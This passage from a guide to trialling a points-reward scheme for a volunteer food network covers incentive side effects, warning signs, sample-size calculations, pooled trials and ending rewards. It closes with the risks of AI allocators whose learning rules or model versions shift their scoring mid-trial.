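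Absence rose mainly among first-year apprentices, with no detectable increase among second-years. In a survey afterwards, apprentices who had been offered money said they would feel less guilty about staying away when they weren't ill. Sliwka and colleagues suggest that newer staff were still learning what the firm considered acceptable, and took the bonus as a sign that absence was normal. A committee that tested its points scheme only on long-standing volunteers could therefore miss most of the harm.

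The waiting teams should know that their turn will come. The supermarket chain told the apprentices who got no bonus that they would get something of equivalent value later, and paid them €120 each after the trial.

Before anyone earns a point, the committee should also write down what would lead it to stop the scheme. For example, it could suspend the points if the rewarded teams give at least an hour less unrequested help a week than the waiting teams, or if a shop stops donating because volunteers have neglected it. Such limits are harder to agree on once people have put months into the scheme and the shops have donated the kitchenware.

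The committee can stop the scheme quickly if it causes harm, but should wait longer before declaring success. *Anatomy of a Contract Change* tracked workers after a change to their pay. Their striking early reactions faded, leaving results close to what standard incentive theory predicts, so a judgement based on the first few weeks would have been wrong.

### Warning signs and innocent explanations

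Each of the three failures leaves signs that a committee can observe, but all of them can have harmless causes.

| Failure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation crowding | Less unrequested help | Exams, holidays or a quiet season |
| Multitasking distortion | More newcomers stay, but volunteers talk to shops less | The shops have had fewer problems |
| Metric gaming | Scores rise, but people who judge the results see no improvement | Volunteers are recording their work more fully, or results take time to show |
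| Metric gaming | Many newcomers quit just after the month that earns points | A month is a natural time to decide |

Comparison with the waiting teams helps with the first two rows, since those teams have the same exams and deal with the same shops. But even a real effect of the reward can be partly harmless. In the supermarket trial, 74% of surveyed apprentices without a bonus strongly agreed that they sometimes came to work ill, compared with 54% of those offered money. Some of the extra absence may therefore have been sick people staying at home, which is good where people handle food. Only 104 apprentices answered the survey, so this explanation still needs checking.

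When scores rise and results stay flat, the committee can take 20 results from before the points were introduced and 20 from after, hide the dates and ask two people to judge them. If the judges see no difference, the committee can check what changed in the records, because volunteers who have only started to log work they always did aren't padding their scores.

Contributions bunched just above a threshold can be a sign of gaming, but they can also come from people setting themselves round-number goals. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) studied programmers who had taken up a challenge to write code for 100 days in a row. Many stopped almost exactly at day 100, even after the website they used had stopped displaying the count. The food network can check whether, before the points existed, newcomers also tended to leave after a month.

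A committee that watches many measures will see some false alarms. If it tests 20 unrelated measures and the scheme has no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" change at the usual 5% level is 64%. The committee should pick one main measure in advance, such as hours of unrequested help, and treat changes in the others as reasons to look more closely.

A trial on the discussion site Reddit shows how this problem can arise. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users small awards from an account that either looked human or was labelled as a bot. A message with each award gave one of four reasons for it, such as clear reasoning or winning a lottery. There were eight award groups and one group that received nothing, each with about 270 people.

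None of the awards made people more active. People who won a bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than people without an award (p = 0.009). The researchers had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected figures, so this result may be due to chance. Halfway through the trial, Reddit also changed how it notified people of awards. A committee should keep a dated list of anything else that changes during its own trial.

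### What 60 volunteers can show

A rule of thumb from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

n = 16 × s² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference the operator wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. The multiplier of 16 comes from two conventional choices. The first is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, which corresponds to 1.96 standard errors. The second is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, which adds 0.84. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* shows that the multiplier is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 16.

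Suppose weekly unrequested help has a standard deviation of 2 hours, and the committee wants to detect a fall of half an hour:

n = 16 × 2² / 0.5² = 256

The trial would need 256 people in each group, and the network has 30. With n = 30, the formula gives a d of about 1.5 hours. If volunteers give three hours of such help a week on average, the network could lose almost half of that time before a trial of this size would reliably show the loss.

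If the points led all 60 volunteers to give half an hour less a week, the network would lose 30 hours a week, but the trial would have only about a 16% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Even if the two groups had exactly equal results, the 95% margin of error would be about an hour either way, so the committee could say that it had found no evidence of harm, but not that the points were harmless.

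These numbers depend on the trial's design. Members of a team tend to behave alike, so assigning whole teams provides less information than assigning the same number of people individually. Comparing each volunteer's help during the trial with their help before it provides more information, because it removes lasting differences between people. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between members of the same team and 0.8 between a volunteer's help before and during the trial.

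| Design | Fall that 30 per group can detect | People per group to detect half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Separate people | 1.5 hours | 256 |
| Whole teams of three | 1.7 hours | 358 |
| Separate people, compared with their own earlier help | 0.9 hours | 102 |

The slips from the first eight weeks are therefore more useful than a few extra volunteers. But if the correlation between earlier and later help is below 0.5, subtracting the earlier figure from the later one makes the comparison less precise. Averaging several weeks of slips makes a correlation that low less likely.

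The stopping rule shouldn't require statistical proof of harm. Even if the points do no harm, a gap of an hour between two groups of 30 will appear by chance in about 3% of weeks, so the committee may sometimes stop a harmless scheme. The volunteers would then lose some coffee, but if a harmful scheme continued, the network could lose people it can't replace.

### What a small community can do instead

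Several networks can run the same trial and pool their data. Nine networks of this size would supply the 512 people for the first design in the table, and 12 would be enough for a trial that assigns whole teams. Each network should have both rewarded and waiting teams, so that a bad winter in one town affects both groups. Grabe, Opitz and Sliwka (2025), in *Shaping Habits in Organizations*, used this approach in 15 firms that install and repair equipment, drawing lots among the technicians within each firm. They could assign individuals because the technicians worked at customers' homes and rarely met. Volunteers who sort vegetables together every Saturday will talk about the points, which may change the behaviour of those who are waiting.

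A single network can compare periods, preferably the same months in different years. It also needs an outside comparison, as the researchers who studied Python's bug bounty had with Java. A food network in a neighbouring town could serve if it doesn't use points and is willing to collect the same slips. Switching the points on and off every month is less useful, because the months without points may show after-effects instead of normal behaviour. The effects of the Haifa day-care fine, for example, continued after the fine was removed.

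The committee should also talk to people who leave, because averages can hide their departure. If three of the 30 rewarded volunteers quit and the rest keep giving three hours a week, their average is still three hours, but the group has lost a tenth of its help. Grabe and colleagues accounted for this in an additional analysis by counting people who had left as producing nothing.

Five conversations can't show how common a reason is, but they can reveal one that nobody had thought of. Someone outside the committee should make the calls, since people may not want to criticise the points to whoever introduced them. Anonymous communities often can't make such calls. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that having a note published had no significant effect on whether its writer stayed, which could mean no effect or one too small to detect. The researchers couldn't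 ask the note writers directly.

A small community can borrow safeguards that larger ones have tested. The food network could not have run the randomised trial of volunteer recommendations at 412 Food Rescue, but it can use the result. It should first check that the safeguard suits its conditions, since a method for choosing among thousands of volunteers may do little for 60 who know each other.

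### Ending the rewards

Removing a reward carries its own risks. In May 2016, GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, removed two counters from people's profiles without warning. The counters showed a person's current and longest streaks of consecutive days with a contribution. Moldon and colleagues reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions.

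| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that went on past 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with only one contribution, within streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, all developers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.3% | 24.0% |

The first row compares streaks that began in early 2016 with those that began in early 2017, and the other rows compare the year before the change with the year after. Long streaks became less than half as common, but people shifted only very slightly away from weekend work. The fall in days with a single contribution suggests that some people had been doing the minimum to keep their streaks going. GitHub may have lost little useful work, though the study did not measure the quality of contributions.

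GitHub removed the counters for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. To partly make up for this, the researchers repeated their analysis of weekend work as if the change had happened in other weeks of 2016. No earlier week showed such a large drop, but some weeks in September and October showed similar drops. GitHub also kept a coloured calendar of each person's activity on their profile, so the study measured the effect of removing one incentive while a weaker one remained.

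Workplace studies have found effects ranging from lasting benefit to lasting harm. Grabe and colleagues followed 829 repair technicians whose client also wanted them to find leads, meaning customers interested in buying something. For 12 weeks, half of the technicians could earn €100 each time they reported at least one lead a week for four weeks in a row. They reported 0.40 more leads a week than they otherwise would have, on top of an average of about 1.3. In the 12 weeks after the bonus ended, they still reported 0.20 more a week.

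The bonus did not depend on a sale, so technicians could have reported customers who wanted nothing. During the bonus, only about a fifth of the extra leads led to a sale, compared with 39% of leads before it. After the bonus ended, about a third of the extra leads did, which suggests that technicians largely stopped reporting the weaker leads. These shares are rough because the underlying estimates are imprecise. Customers' ratings of the visits did not get detectably worse. In a survey after the bonus ended, the technicians who had earned it said they enjoyed the sales conversations more, though only about 30% of technicians responded.

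By contrast, the first-year apprentices in the supermarket trial were still absent more often in the six months after their bonus ended. The difference may lie in how people saw the task beforehand. Turning up for work was already an obligation, which a bonus could weaken, whereas selling was a new chore that few technicians had tried often enough to like. If this explanation is right, the committee can more safely end a reward for learning an unfamiliar job than one for keeping a promise to work a shift.

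When rewards end, behaviour sometimes just returns to its earlier level. In *Prosocial and Financial Incentives for Biodiversity Conservation* (2024), payments led users of a nature app to post about 57% more species. The increase disappeared after the payments ended, but posting did not fall below where it had started.

After Scotland stopped paying its doctors for meeting quality targets, performance on 12 of 16 measures fell within a year compared with England, which kept the payments. The share of patients with serious mental illness who had a care plan on record fell by 31 percentage points. Part of that drop may be missing paperwork, because doctors recorded a plan by ticking a box. Even the measures of blood pressure control required a recent reading, so a patient nobody had measured counted as a failure. Morales and colleagues found no significant difference from England in flu vaccination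 after three years.

The committee should therefore keep collecting the slips after the points end, and should end the points for half the teams first. None of these studies compared a sudden end with a gradual one, so they don't show which is safer.

### An allocator that changes its own rules

These comparisons all assume that the scheme stays the same during the trial. An allocator that learns from each week's results may be running a different scheme by the end.

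An AI might try two rules, one rewarding early check-ins, which reduces unrequested help by an hour a week, and one rewarding help for newcomers, which raises it by an hour. If both fill the same number of shifts and the AI measures only that, luck in the first few weeks will decide which rule it settles on. If 20 towns run the same trial, about ten will find that the AI does harm and ten that it does good. Recruiting more volunteers in each town won't resolve this, because each town still ends up with one rule or the other. The average effect across the towns will be about zero, even though unrequested help changes by an hour a week in every town.

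Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, prove that with standard learning algorithms, some repetitions of the same trial can find a clearly positive effect and others a clearly negative one, even with an unlimited number of participants. They propose algorithms that settle on the same rule each time, which makes many ordinary analyses reliable again. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026) reviews other statistical remedies and stresses that each depends on its own assumptions and has to fit the particular algorithm. Freezing the rules until the trial is over would be easier for a volunteer committee. If the allocator has to keep learning, the committee can compare teams that have it with teams that don't, but many towns would have to repeat the trial to show how much the allocator's effect varies.

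Even if the instructions are frozen, the AI's decisions can change when the company that supplies it replaces the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of two AI models review the same scientific papers. The share they accepted fell by 52 percentage points between versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between versions of Gemini. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a new version of a Mistral model moved 59% of the proposals in the old version's top 30% out of that group. It also gave 93% of all proposals the same score.

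*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that one update of Claude Sonnet moved its essay scores by 45 points in one direction, and the next moved them by 133 points in the other. An operator therefore can't correct for these shifts by assuming that newer models are stricter. In the food network, such an update could look like a sudden improvement or loss of effort, even though the volunteers had changed nothing.

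The committee can check for changes in the AI's scoring by keeping 30 old weekly records and having the AI score them again every month. If the scores change by more than they do when the same version scores the records twice, the AI has changed. The committee should then suspend the points, check the new scores by hand and restart the comparison between the teams.
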